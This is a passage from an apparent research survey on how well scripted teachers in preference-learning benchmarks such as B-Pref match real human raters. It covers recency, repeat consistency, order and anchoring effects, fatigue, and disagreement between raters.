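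The formula seems to weight the end of short clips too heavily. If a 50-step clip lasts two seconds, most of the weight falls on the last 0.4 seconds. A rater would have to forget most of what happened half a second earlier, which is hard to believe of someone watching attentively who may be able to replay the clip.

Raters may prefer good endings because of what they expect to happen next, rather than because they forget what came earlier. The raters in the delivery game gave almost full weight to the value of the end state, which fits this explanation. In the example of the two cars, Myopic would prefer the car about to hit the wall if the other car's scrape came late in its segment, but a rater who was thinking ahead would prefer the car that scraped.

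### Weight on critical moments

Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer learns importance weights that hint at which moments matter to raters. It multiplies each step's reward by a weight that depends on the whole segment. In two example clips of the ant robot in a maze, the weights spiked when the ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. That looks more like the "peak" in the peak–end rule than like Myopic's steady rise towards the last step.

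This is only suggestive, because two example clips can't establish a general pattern. The weights also come from a model fitted to the researchers' own answers, and they don't directly show what anyone paid attention to. A large weight on a small reward can have the same effect as a small weight on a large one, so the network could have fitted the same answers with different weights and rewards.

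The model's rewards can also depend on earlier steps, which has clearer practical value. With 300 human answers, Preference Transformer was used to train a one-legged robot to do double backflips, while a model that scored each step separately failed. The second rotation looks much like the first, so a reward based only on the robot's current position and movement can't easily reflect how many rotations it has completed.

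### One pair, three teachers

A peak–end teacher would be easy to write. It could score each segment by averaging its most extreme reward, good or bad, with its last one. We can compare it with B-Pref's teachers on two 50-step segments. In segment A, the robot walks quickly and earns 1 point per step, except at step 10, where it stumbles badly and loses 5 points. In segment B, it walks steadily and earns 0.8 points per step.

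| Teacher | Segment A | Segment B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 44 | 40 | A |
| Myopic | 9.86 | 7.96 | A |
| Peak–end | −2 | 0.8 | B |

Myopic almost ignores the stumble because it came 40 steps before the end. The peak–end teacher gives it half the weight.

If the stumble moves to the last step, Myopic's score for A drops to 3.95, so Myopic switches to B. The peak–end teacher still picks B, and the oracle still picks A because the total hasn't changed. Researchers could show raters pairs like these with the stumble at different points. If raters chose B steadily more often as the stumble got later, that would support something like Myopic, while a strong dislike of the stumble wherever it came would support a rule based on the peak. Researchers would also need to vary how well the robot recovers, since a late stumble may put raters off simply because the robot looks about to fall.

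## Does the same rater give the same answer twice?

Human raters usually give the same answer twice, but far from always. When people compared the same two robot clips again within a session, they repeated their answer about 79% of the time. When people compared the same two chatbot replies again after three days, they did so 68% of the time. B-Pref's Mistake teacher would repeat its answer 82% of the time, which is close to the result for clips and well above the result for chatbot replies, although ties may explain much of the gap for chatbot replies.

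Stoc is the only other B-Pref teacher that can give different answers to the same query at the same stage of training. The remaining four follow fixed rules, so they would repeat every answer, including the wrong ones.

### From repeat agreement to a flip rate

Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every query but gives the opposite answer with probability ε, independently each time. Two answers match if the rater flips neither of them or both:

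repeat agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

With B-Pref's ε of 0.1, this gives 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. With ε = 0.2 it gives 68%. To go the other way, write A for the repeat agreement:

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

Converting repeat agreement into a flip rate tends to understate how often raters err. If a rater is always right on half the queries and guesses on the other half, the average flip rate is 25% and repeat agreement is 75%, but the formula converts that 75% into a flip rate of 15%.

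### Robot clips, a few minutes apart

In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 42 people compared videos of a simulated robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. Each person judged 105 different pairs. Ten times during the session, the software also repeated a randomly chosen pair that the person had already judged. Participants did not know how many repeats there would be.

Half the raters used an ordinary interface with two videos side by side. They gave the same answer on 79% of the repeats, which implies a flip rate of 12%. With only 21 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 79% runs from about 72% to 86%, which includes the Mistake teacher's 82%.

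This is the best support so far for B-Pref's choice of 10%, but it's weak. The average repeat came about 30 pairs after the original, or roughly six minutes of rating, so memory probably helped raters repeat their answers. The videos also showed whole successful attempts of up to several seconds, while most benchmark clips last a second or two and include many failures. The study had no ground-truth reward, so raters could have consistently given answers that a benchmark would count as wrong.

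The other 21 people used an interface that marked key moments, such as collisions, and highlighted unusual features of each attempt. It also alerted raters when they had contradicted themselves and suggested a break. They gave the same answer on 89% of repeats, which implies a flip rate of 6%. They also spent more time on each pair (16 seconds instead of 12), and the software selected their pairs differently, so it's hard to say what made them more consistent. But if changing the interface and procedure can halve the flip rate, no single value of ε is correct for human raters.

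In the ordinary group, individual raters' scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten repeats per rater, chance alone would produce about 13, so these data can't show whether some raters were much more consistent than others.

Metcalf and colleagues' crowd data can't be used to calculate a comparable figure for walking tasks, because their platform barred anyone from judging the same pair twice. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) offers indirect evidence from three games, in which 50 people gave feedback while the agent played. They often gave very different scores to moments that looked almost identical. However, the paper shows only selected examples and doesn't report a rate, and the raters may have been reacting to what had just happened.

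Better data would not take long to collect. About 70 repeated questions would usually be enough to tell 82% agreement from 68%, and Christiano and colleagues' contractors could have answered them in about five minutes. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns, however, that repeats add time and cost, and that longer sessions can make raters careless.

### Chatbot replies, three days apart

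For text, ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned to judge 75 pairs of replies a second time. They preferred the same reply again in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better".

| Comparison | Same answer | 95% interval | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips, ordinary interface | 79% | 72–86% | 12% |
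| Clips, aided interface | 89% | 82–96% | 6% |
| Text, all pairs | 68% | 57–77% | 20% |
| Text, "much better" at first | 74% | 60–84% | 15% |
| Text, "slightly better" at first | 59% | 41–74% | 29% |

The intervals for text treat the 75 comparisons as independent. Since they came from only ten people, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

If every changed answer was a flip, these raters flipped twice as often as the Mistake teacher. But they could also answer "about the same", and the 68% counts a switch to that answer as a change. The researchers don't report how many of the 24 changes were ties. In the main study, 18% of answers were ties. At that rate, about 14 of the 75 repeats would be ties, and raters would have picked the same reply in 51 of the other 61, or 84%, which implies a flip rate of 9%.

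People probably call fewer ties on pairs where they've already picked a winner, so the best guess is between 9% and 20%. The Mistake teacher may reverse preferences about as often as people do, but it leaves out cases where a preference becomes a tie.

Slight preferences changed more often than strong ones, as you would expect if people, like Stoc, waver more on close calls. But with so few comparisons, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

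*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its model only on the strong preferences, which the model predicts with 72.8% accuracy. The paper describes this as approaching the raters' own consistency of 73.9%. A model could score above that figure, because repeat agreement compares two noisy answers with each other. If raters flip 15% of their answers, a model that knew their settled preferences would match 85% of those answers.

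Some judgments about text are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. No score moved by more than one point. However, these raters judged similarity rather than preference, and allowing a one-point shift is a lenient standard. The other study counted a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a change, and that is also a one-point shift.

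### Which queries get different answers?

To see which queries people answer inconsistently, researchers need to repeat the same query many times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using moral choices rather than clips or chatbot text. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the sides and the order of the details shuffled.

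The larger of their two experiments showed 82 participants each of these pairs twice per session. People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contentious pairs. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 68% and 79% above, because they measure agreement with a person's usual choice. A rater who makes the usual choice 86% of the time has a flip rate of 14%, and any two of that rater's answers to the same pair match about 76% of the time.

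Few of the changed answers look accidental. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on the contentious pairs. They were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult and on those that took them longer.

These people gave inconsistent answers on under 1% of easy choices and 12% to 14% of hard ones, so a fixed error rate can't describe them. Boerstler and colleagues chose pairs that were either easy or contentious, which exaggerates the contrast, and a moral choice about patients is very different from a choice between two walking robots. But Stoc would predict this pattern, while Mistake would not.

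### When there is no preference to repeat

So far, a changed answer has counted as an error. It may instead mean that the rater had no preference to begin with, or had good reasons for both answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who train language models on human ratings have neglected this possibility. They sort responses into four types, with examples from people who scored the same chatbot reply more than once:

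- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. One person scored the same "Hi there!" greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
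- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task or the rater's attention. One person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the question.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though it may not be fully settled. One person scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement 63 and 85.

In 1964, Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart sometimes gave almost random answers. Psychologists later showed that people judge "90% survival" and "10% mortality" differently, although the two phrases mean the same thing.

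Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to measure how often people score similar items inconsistently. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. The researchers paired similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

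Neither percentage is a test–retest result. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved virtually identical replies, so some of the differences in judgment in the other 71 may reflect real differences between the replies. The paper's appendix gives a rate of 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, using 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and doesn't reconcile the two figures.

The PluriHarms figure has a bigger problem, which is that it counts some expected differences in score as inconsistency. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request really was worse than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases (over 40%), raters scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues expected. The three pairs that differed only in wording give a fairer estimate. Their scores were more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases and more than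 30 apart in 17%.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected only inconsistent cases, so the counts don't measure how often raters lack a preference in general. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. Predictably, all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and the like were classed as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same from outside.

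Both types could easily occur with clips. Few people will have a view on which of two flailing robots is doing better. Lyu and colleagues' interviews with 12 other raters include something close to a constructed preference. One man at first thought knocking a can over was a serious fault, because the robot would probably fail to grab it, but he changed his priorities after seeing the robot grab a fallen can. If he had judged an early pair again, a different answer would have reflected something he had learned. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses repeats to look for such changes, comparing people's labels for the same texts before and after the main task.

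### Would a richer noise model be enough?

A natural reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a better statistical model could account for all this. The Bradley–Terry model can be extended to give each rater and each query its own noise level. The greeting would then get a very high noise level and have little effect on what is learned.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but think the four types need different remedies. They would discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, repair the task where it causes artifacts, and learn from what remains. They also argue that inconsistency is related to the ratings people give. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Giving those raters less weight would therefore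 make the combined verdict stricter as well as less noisy.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because "inconsistency" here means how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's scores. It no longer refers to repeated or reworded items. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones would also count as inconsistent, so the more permissive raters may just have drawn finer distinctions.

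The noise-model reply works well for non-attitudes, which a script can imitate by answering certain queries at random, but constructed preferences are harder to imitate. A rater who cares about both speed and safety might judge by speed in some sessions and by safety in others. Asked to compare a fast robot that bumps into things with a slow, careful one, this rater would pick each about half the time over many sessions, just like someone with no opinion. Within one session, though, the answers would all favor the same robot. An agent trained on that session would learn to value only speed or only safety, and asking more questions in the same session wouldn't help. None of B-Pref's noisy teachers can reproduce this problem, because they draw each error independently, so more queries do help.

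## Do order, anchors and fatigue change people's ratings?

Order, anchors and fatigue can all change how people rate text and web pages, though by very different amounts. In the best experiments, swapping two options on the screen moved preferences by 2 to 11 percentage points. Making people guess before they had any useful information lowered their accuracy by 14 points. The evidence on fatigue is mixed, partly because raters also improve with practice. Hardly any of this research uses clips of robots or games.

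B-Pref has no setting for order, anchors or fatigue, so the odds that its scripted teacher prefers one clip in a given pair don't depend on which clip is on the left, what the last query showed or how long the session has lasted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names fatigue and query order as problems in collecting preferences, but it draws largely on studies of recommender systems.

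### Does the side of the screen matter?

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, tested for position bias by showing 1,000 untrained people two pages of Bing search results side by side. The pages differed only in their background, which was white on one and a neon green on the other that made the text hard to read. Half the people saw the green page on the left and half saw it on the right. It got 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right.

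Experienced judges showed a much smaller bias. Thomas and colleagues had them compare about 5,000 pairs of result pages, five times in each arrangement, and being on the left gave a page an advantage of about 2%. That hardly matters if one page is far better, but it could decide a comparison between two nearly identical versions of a search engine.

*PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons of language model replies with the two replies swapped. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Random changes of mind also lower that figure, so position bias must have been small.

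In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters leaned the other way, preferring the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from pairs where they called one reply only slightly better. Stronger models may have written more of the second replies, which would fit with the raters' separate helpfulness scores favouring the second reply by a similar margin. But position bias could also have affected those scores, because the same people gave them with both replies in front of them.

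Results on order effects also conflict when people choose among more than two options. In *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) found that people strongly preferred answers near the top of a list, and that this preference grew when there were more choices and when people could see which answers were popular. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering four-option questions in random order picked the first option 21% of the time, less than the 25% expected by chance.

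An average can also hide a few extreme raters. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) looked for position bias in each of 346 people who judged which of two documents was harder to read. It flagged six, four who favoured the left and two who favoured the right. On one set of image pairs, it flagged 20 people, all of whom favoured the left, and 13 of them never chose the right. One picked the left image in all 96 comparisons, which looks more like clicking through the task than a subtle perceptual bias.

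If researchers know which option was where, they can correct for the bias. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, added such factors to the Bradley–Terry model and got more accurate rankings from crowd data. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) estimates the effect of position partly from ratings collected in random order, then uses it to adjust ratings that were not. The simplest correction adds a constant b to the score of whatever is on the left:

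P(left preferred) = exp(R_left + b) / (exp(R_left + b) + exp(R_right))

The votes on the green page imply a bonus b of about 0.29 for the left-hand option. With that bonus, a rater would choose the left-hand option 57% of the time when both options are equally good. If the left-hand option were better by 3 points, the bonus would only raise its chance of being chosen from 95% to 96%. This kind of bias therefore matters mostly when the two options are close in quality.

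Clips are often shown side by side, but no published study seems to have swapped their sides and measured the difference. If software assigns the sides at random, a bias towards the left-hand clip mostly adds noise and doesn't favour any particular behaviour.

### Does one query affect the next?

Earlier items can influence a rating in two opposite ways. A mediocre clip can look good after a terrible one (a contrast effect), or its rating can stay close to the previous rating (assimilation).

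MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested for carry-over with an agent's behaviour. People trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a goal quickly without walking on the green squares. After each step they moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward). In the first two rounds, some people's dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a safe detour and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback on the first step of that round, which was the same for everyone:

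| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step if the dog had previously done worse and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues think trainers judge an action against what the agent usually does, which they express as the advantage, A = Q − V. Q is the expected reward after taking the action, and V is the expected reward from the agent's current behaviour. As the agent improves, V rises, so trainers no longer praise an action they once praised.

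Simple contrast doesn't explain the whole pattern, because it would make feedback harshest after good behaviour. However, the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had also told people beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the effect didn't come only from what people had just watched.

It's also unclear how much of this carries over to preference queries. A rater whose standards have risen will presumably mark down both clips, which may leave the choice between them unchanged. Higher standards could still affect whether the rater skips the query because both clips look bad.

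Researchers have found both contrast and assimilation in ratings of text, meaning that ratings can move away from earlier items or toward them. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that texts seemed more objective after several very subjective ones in a row. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which people judged 20 documents of high or low quality and then 28 more. Scores for the later documents moved away from the quality of the first batch, and the groups differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

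Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, found assimilation instead. People who had just judged a document "perfect" were more likely to call the next one perfect too. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in over 300,000 labels from almost 600 Bing judges. When the first label of a session was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". When the first was "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common. Differences in the documents each judge received are unlikely to explain this, because the software shuffled the documents and the first label's influence faded after about ten more.

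Thomas and colleagues suggest that judges start from their earlier score and adjust it for any difference they notice. Judges would then stay near the earlier score when the difference is hard to see, and may exaggerate the difference when it is obvious. This could reconcile the results, but it remains a guess because the experiments also differed in length, topics and scale.

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* also found that annotators' judgments changed with the order of the items. But *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) found no sign that students comparing class projects favoured the ones they had seen first (p = 0.39) or last (p = 0.91).

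In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), crowd workers sorted circles into ten ranked bins, one circle at a time. They were paid for accuracy and could not revise earlier answers. The researchers then compared the average score at each position in the sequence. This design would also suit clips. Researchers could show the same query to some raters after a run of falls and to others after a run of good walking.

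### How strongly does an anchor pull?

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier or displayed value on a later judgment. Judges in a Bing session create their own anchor when they assign the first label. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, deliberately added an anchor to a task where crowd workers judged whether a document was relevant to a topic.

The workers first had to judge a document's relevance from only its age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index". These details are little help, and the workers were right 49% of the time. They then saw the title and full text and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 81% for a control group that saw everything at once. We would expect 67% if about 44% of the first guesses had been left unchanged and the other answers had been as accurate as the control group's. When Eickhoff reversed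 the stages, so that workers read the document before seeing the other details, accuracy matched the control group's.

The effect held up in a larger test with 4,500 topic–document pairs, each judged by three workers. Overall accuracy was 63% with the two-stage procedure and 79% without it. The anchor also changed which search systems appeared to be best. When Eickhoff used the labels to rank systems from past contests, the correlations with rankings based on expert labels were between 0.74 and 0.93 for ordinary crowd labels and between 0.53 and 0.72 for anchored ones.

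Showing people other raters' answers has a similar effect. When Eickhoff displayed invented votes, workers followed the supposed majority, but a fairly even split had little influence. Displaying real votes lowered accuracy from 80% to 76%, apparently because later workers copied a few early mistakes. Teams that show earlier answers to help raters therefore risk increasing agreement while reducing accuracy.

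*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) describes a related experiment in which some raters of chatbot replies see a reference text with a score of 100. The researchers expected this anchor to make scores both higher and more consistent. If it does, the biased ratings would look better than those given without the anchor when only consistency is checked.

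Eickhoff found another effect that needs at least three options. When people chose the most relevant of three documents, they picked an irrelevant one 12% of the time if the third document was unrelated, but 35% of the time if the third was a similar, worse version of it. An ordinary preference query has only two segments, so this effect can't arise within one query.

Most preference queries don't display a score or ask for a guess in advance, so they avoid the strongest anchors in these experiments. Anchoring becomes a risk when designers add something to speed up rating, such as the reward model's own prediction. In the delivery game, displayed numbers changed raters' choices a lot, but those numbers were correct and relevant. No experiment seems to have put a meaningless or wrong number next to a clip.

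### Fatigue and practice

A tired rater and an experienced one may both answer faster, so you can't tell fatigue from practice by speed alone. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that labelling times dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets, as you would expect if people were learning the task.

Thomas and colleagues found that Bing judges also sped up, by 0.16 seconds per label. Over a session, their scores rose by about 1.09 points an hour on a 100-point scale and became more alike. The researchers attributed this to fatigue, since checking a document properly takes effort and a tired judge may just give it a passing score. That is plausible, but higher and more uniform scores aren't necessarily less accurate. At night, scores instead fell the longer people worked. The drift was also small compared with the differences between judges, whose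 typical scores differed by 13 points between the first and third quartiles.

A general rise in scores should have little effect on comparisons between two clips, because it applies to both. Inattention is a bigger danger, and researchers need queries with known answers to detect it.

Participants in *Social Turing Tests* (2012) tried to tell real social-network profiles from fake ones, so their answers could be marked right or wrong. Everyone got faster as they went on. The crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall, while the experts' held steady. However, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers' quality stayed consistent for as long as they worked on a task. Crowd workers can usually stop when they like, so the tired ones may have left. A contractor hired to finish a training run has less freedom to stop, and some of Christiano and colleagues' raters spent up to five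 hours on one run.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looks for signs that people are labeling without thinking. It measured how many times in a row three annotators gave the same label over seven batches of text. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, mainly for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. But the runs could also have lengthened because the later texts called for one label more often. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label makes up 60% of the answers and the others 20% each, it is about 1.8.

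Rules about breaks seem to rest mostly on experience. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of internet memes, required a break of 10 to 15 minutes after every 45 to 50 minutes of labelling. It also capped each annotator at about 40 to 50 memes a day, because annotators said their attention slipped beyond that. Neither this project nor any other study here tested whether annotators given fewer breaks produced worse labels.

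Lyu and colleagues found that people comparing robot clips spent less time on each pair as the session went on. They attribute this to growing familiarity with the task, but boredom could also be a cause, since one participant in their earlier interviews called the work "incredibly tedious" after only 36 pairs. In the main study, people with the ordinary interface gave less consistent answers than those with the aided one, but they weren't significantly less confident. Asking raters how they feel may therefore be a poor way to tell when their answers have become unreliable.

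Lyu and colleagues' design could also show whether consistency falls during a session, because the software repeated a pair at the end of each of ten blocks. But only 21 people used each interface, so there are 21 repeats at each point, enough to detect a sharp drop but not a gradual decline. None of these studies establishes whether tired raters call more ties.

### What if all the raters are under the same strain?

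Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress could push raters in the same direction. This would do more harm than random carelessness from fatigue, because random errors tend to cancel out. For example, people who spend their days reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer chatbot replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measured effect.

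Its argument about averaging is simple. Suppose unstressed raters would prefer reply A with probability p. If a fraction f of the answers come from raters under strain, and strain changes their probability by δ, the overall probability is

p + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Collecting more answers under the same conditions only gives a more precise estimate of 53%. If strain pushed people in different directions, the average δ could be zero, and the problem would disappear with enough data.

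The shift remains even if raters answer independently of one another, because the effect has a consistent direction. When raters under the same conditions also make correlated judgments, their answers contain less information than those of the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't make the average shift larger, but it makes the shift harder to estimate.

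These numbers are illustrative. Most evidence that annotation work causes lasting strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from people who compare chatbot replies. A direct test would need to follow individual raters and record what they had been reading, which usually requires a company's private data. Preferences that stayed stable within sessions, after accounting for topic, would count against the hypothesis.

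The planned pilot study will measure the emotional style of replies from three versions of a publicly available language model, to see whether the proposed measures work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that even a clear difference between the versions wouldn't show that raters' stress had caused it.

Some of Bing's search-quality judges may have shifted their ratings in the same direction in April 2021. A quality score that normally varied by about 0.1 points a day dropped by nearly 1.5 points, mostly because of judges in a few countries. Thomas and colleagues knew of no change to the search engine that would explain the drop, and the score recovered when they collected new labels. The judges may have been tired or hungry, since a major religious festival had just begun in many of those countries, but nobody asked them whether they were.

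Clips of a stumbling robot are unlikely to distress raters, so the prediction about comforting replies has no obvious counterpart in clip rating. The averaging argument still applies to anything that affects all the clip raters in the same way, such as a deadline that makes them judge each clip by its first second.

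## Can a team of scripts reproduce disagreement between raters?

A team of scripts can reproduce some of the disagreement between raters. If the scripted teachers all use the same reward function, they split on close calls and make scattered mistakes on clear ones. Real raters can also split firmly on a clear query because they judge by different standards, and this kind of disagreement is mostly missing from the largest scripted team built from B-Pref's faults. Other researchers have given simulated raters different reward functions, but none seems to have based them on measurements of real people.

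### How much do raters agree?

Among the raters Metcalf and colleagues recruited, Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If raters chose between two answers and used them equally often, two raters would match 55% of the time at the first value and about 73% at the second, though these raters had four answers, so their real percentages were different. A team of Mistake teachers would match 82% of the time in every round, for a kappa of 0.64.

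A team of Stoc teachers could reproduce the rise in agreement. Early in training, two flailing robots earn similar rewards, so each teacher's answer is close to random. The gap in rewards should widen as the agent learns to walk, making the teachers more likely to agree. Metcalf and colleagues explain the human trend in much the same way, suggesting that later pairs more often included one clearly better clip. Low agreement early in training therefore doesn't prove that the raters wanted different things.

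The agents that Metcalf and colleagues trained on first-round pairs chosen by agreement, or at random, earned these normalized returns:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement (100 pairs) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random selection (100 pairs) | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement (100 pairs) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The lowest-agreement pairs produced the worst agent on every task, so labels that raters disagree about do seem to be less useful. But the highest-agreement pairs produced a better agent than a random selection only on running, and by less than a standard deviation. The highest- and lowest-agreement sets also overlapped. Only 173 of the 200 pairs were usable, so the top and bottom hundred had 27 pairs in common. Only about 30 pairs reached a kappa of around 0.5, so raters still disagreed a good deal about most of the "highest agreement"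 set.

Few clip studies break the answers down by rater. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does so for two tasks. Five people watched simulated robot hands and chose the more human-like movement. On those two tasks, most raters leaned the same way as the group, but some leaned the other way. Each rater saw a different random selection of clips, which could account for some of the differences.

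Ding and colleagues told their raters to choose only when they saw a clear difference. When the same people later compared the finished agents, they answered "not sure" 51% to 62% of the time. The "not sure" option removes many close comparisons and may make raters look more alike than if they had to choose.

Recent agreement figures for text are close to the late-round figure for clips. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two raters picked the same winner 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, with a kappa of 0.52. The similarity may well be a coincidence, since the tasks and the possible answers differ.

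### Errors, standards and values

Disagreement between raters has at least three sources:

- Independent errors are slips and moments of wavering. One rater's errors have nothing to do with another's.
- Different standards arise when raters apply the same instruction in different ways. The agent that Metcalf and colleagues' crowd taught to walk sometimes had both feet off the ground, so technically it was running. One rater might count that as excellent walking and another as a failure.
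- Different values arise when raters see the same thing in a clip but want different things from the robot. One might want speed and another a steady gait.

Researchers can tell these apart only if the same people answer the same queries more than once. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as the correct answer plus deviations from three sources: the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. In its example, two people each label some claims twice. If one answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, their difference is lasting. If one person answers "true" and then "false", the cause is momentary. If both make the same mistake both times, the item is probably hard.

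Chew and colleagues also consider tasks where each rater has a personal correct answer, so a lasting difference between raters need not be an error. They tested their model on a dataset in which people judged how pairs of sentences relate, and found evidence for all of these kinds of variation.

Comparing how often raters match their own earlier answers with how often they match each other's can separate lasting differences from random error. Suppose raters share the same settled preferences but reverse 10% of their answers at random. Each rater then matches their own earlier answers 82% of the time, and another rater's equally often. If two raters have the same error rate but opposite settled preferences on 20% of queries, each still matches their own answers 82% of the time, but they match each other's only 69% of the time, a 13-point gap that comes entirely from their lasting differences.

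Abercrombie and colleagues found a gap of 7 points on short texts. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* probably had lasting differences too. When they scored the similarity of two replies a second time, their scores moved by a third of a point or less on average, on a five-point scale. Yet agreement between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. (These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle items with different numbers of ratings.)

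Repeated ratings can't distinguish differences in standards from differences in values, because both are stable. Changing the instruction might help distinguish them. If raters disagree only about what "walking" means, telling them whether running counts should bring their answers together. Raters with different values might follow the new rule while still wanting something else, or they might ignore it.

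Some lasting differences between raters matter less when they compare clips than when they score them. *VetScore* (2026) asked people to rate how harmful claims about animal health could be, and found that some raters were consistently more sensitive to harm than others. A strict rater who compares two clips will presumably mark both down, which may leave the choice unchanged. Strictness would matter more if the rater had to approve or reject one clip at a time, or decide whether two bad clips were worth comparing.

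### Why do people split over text?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of why raters disagree. It uses two collections of chatbot replies: MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

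The researchers then examined samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
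| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
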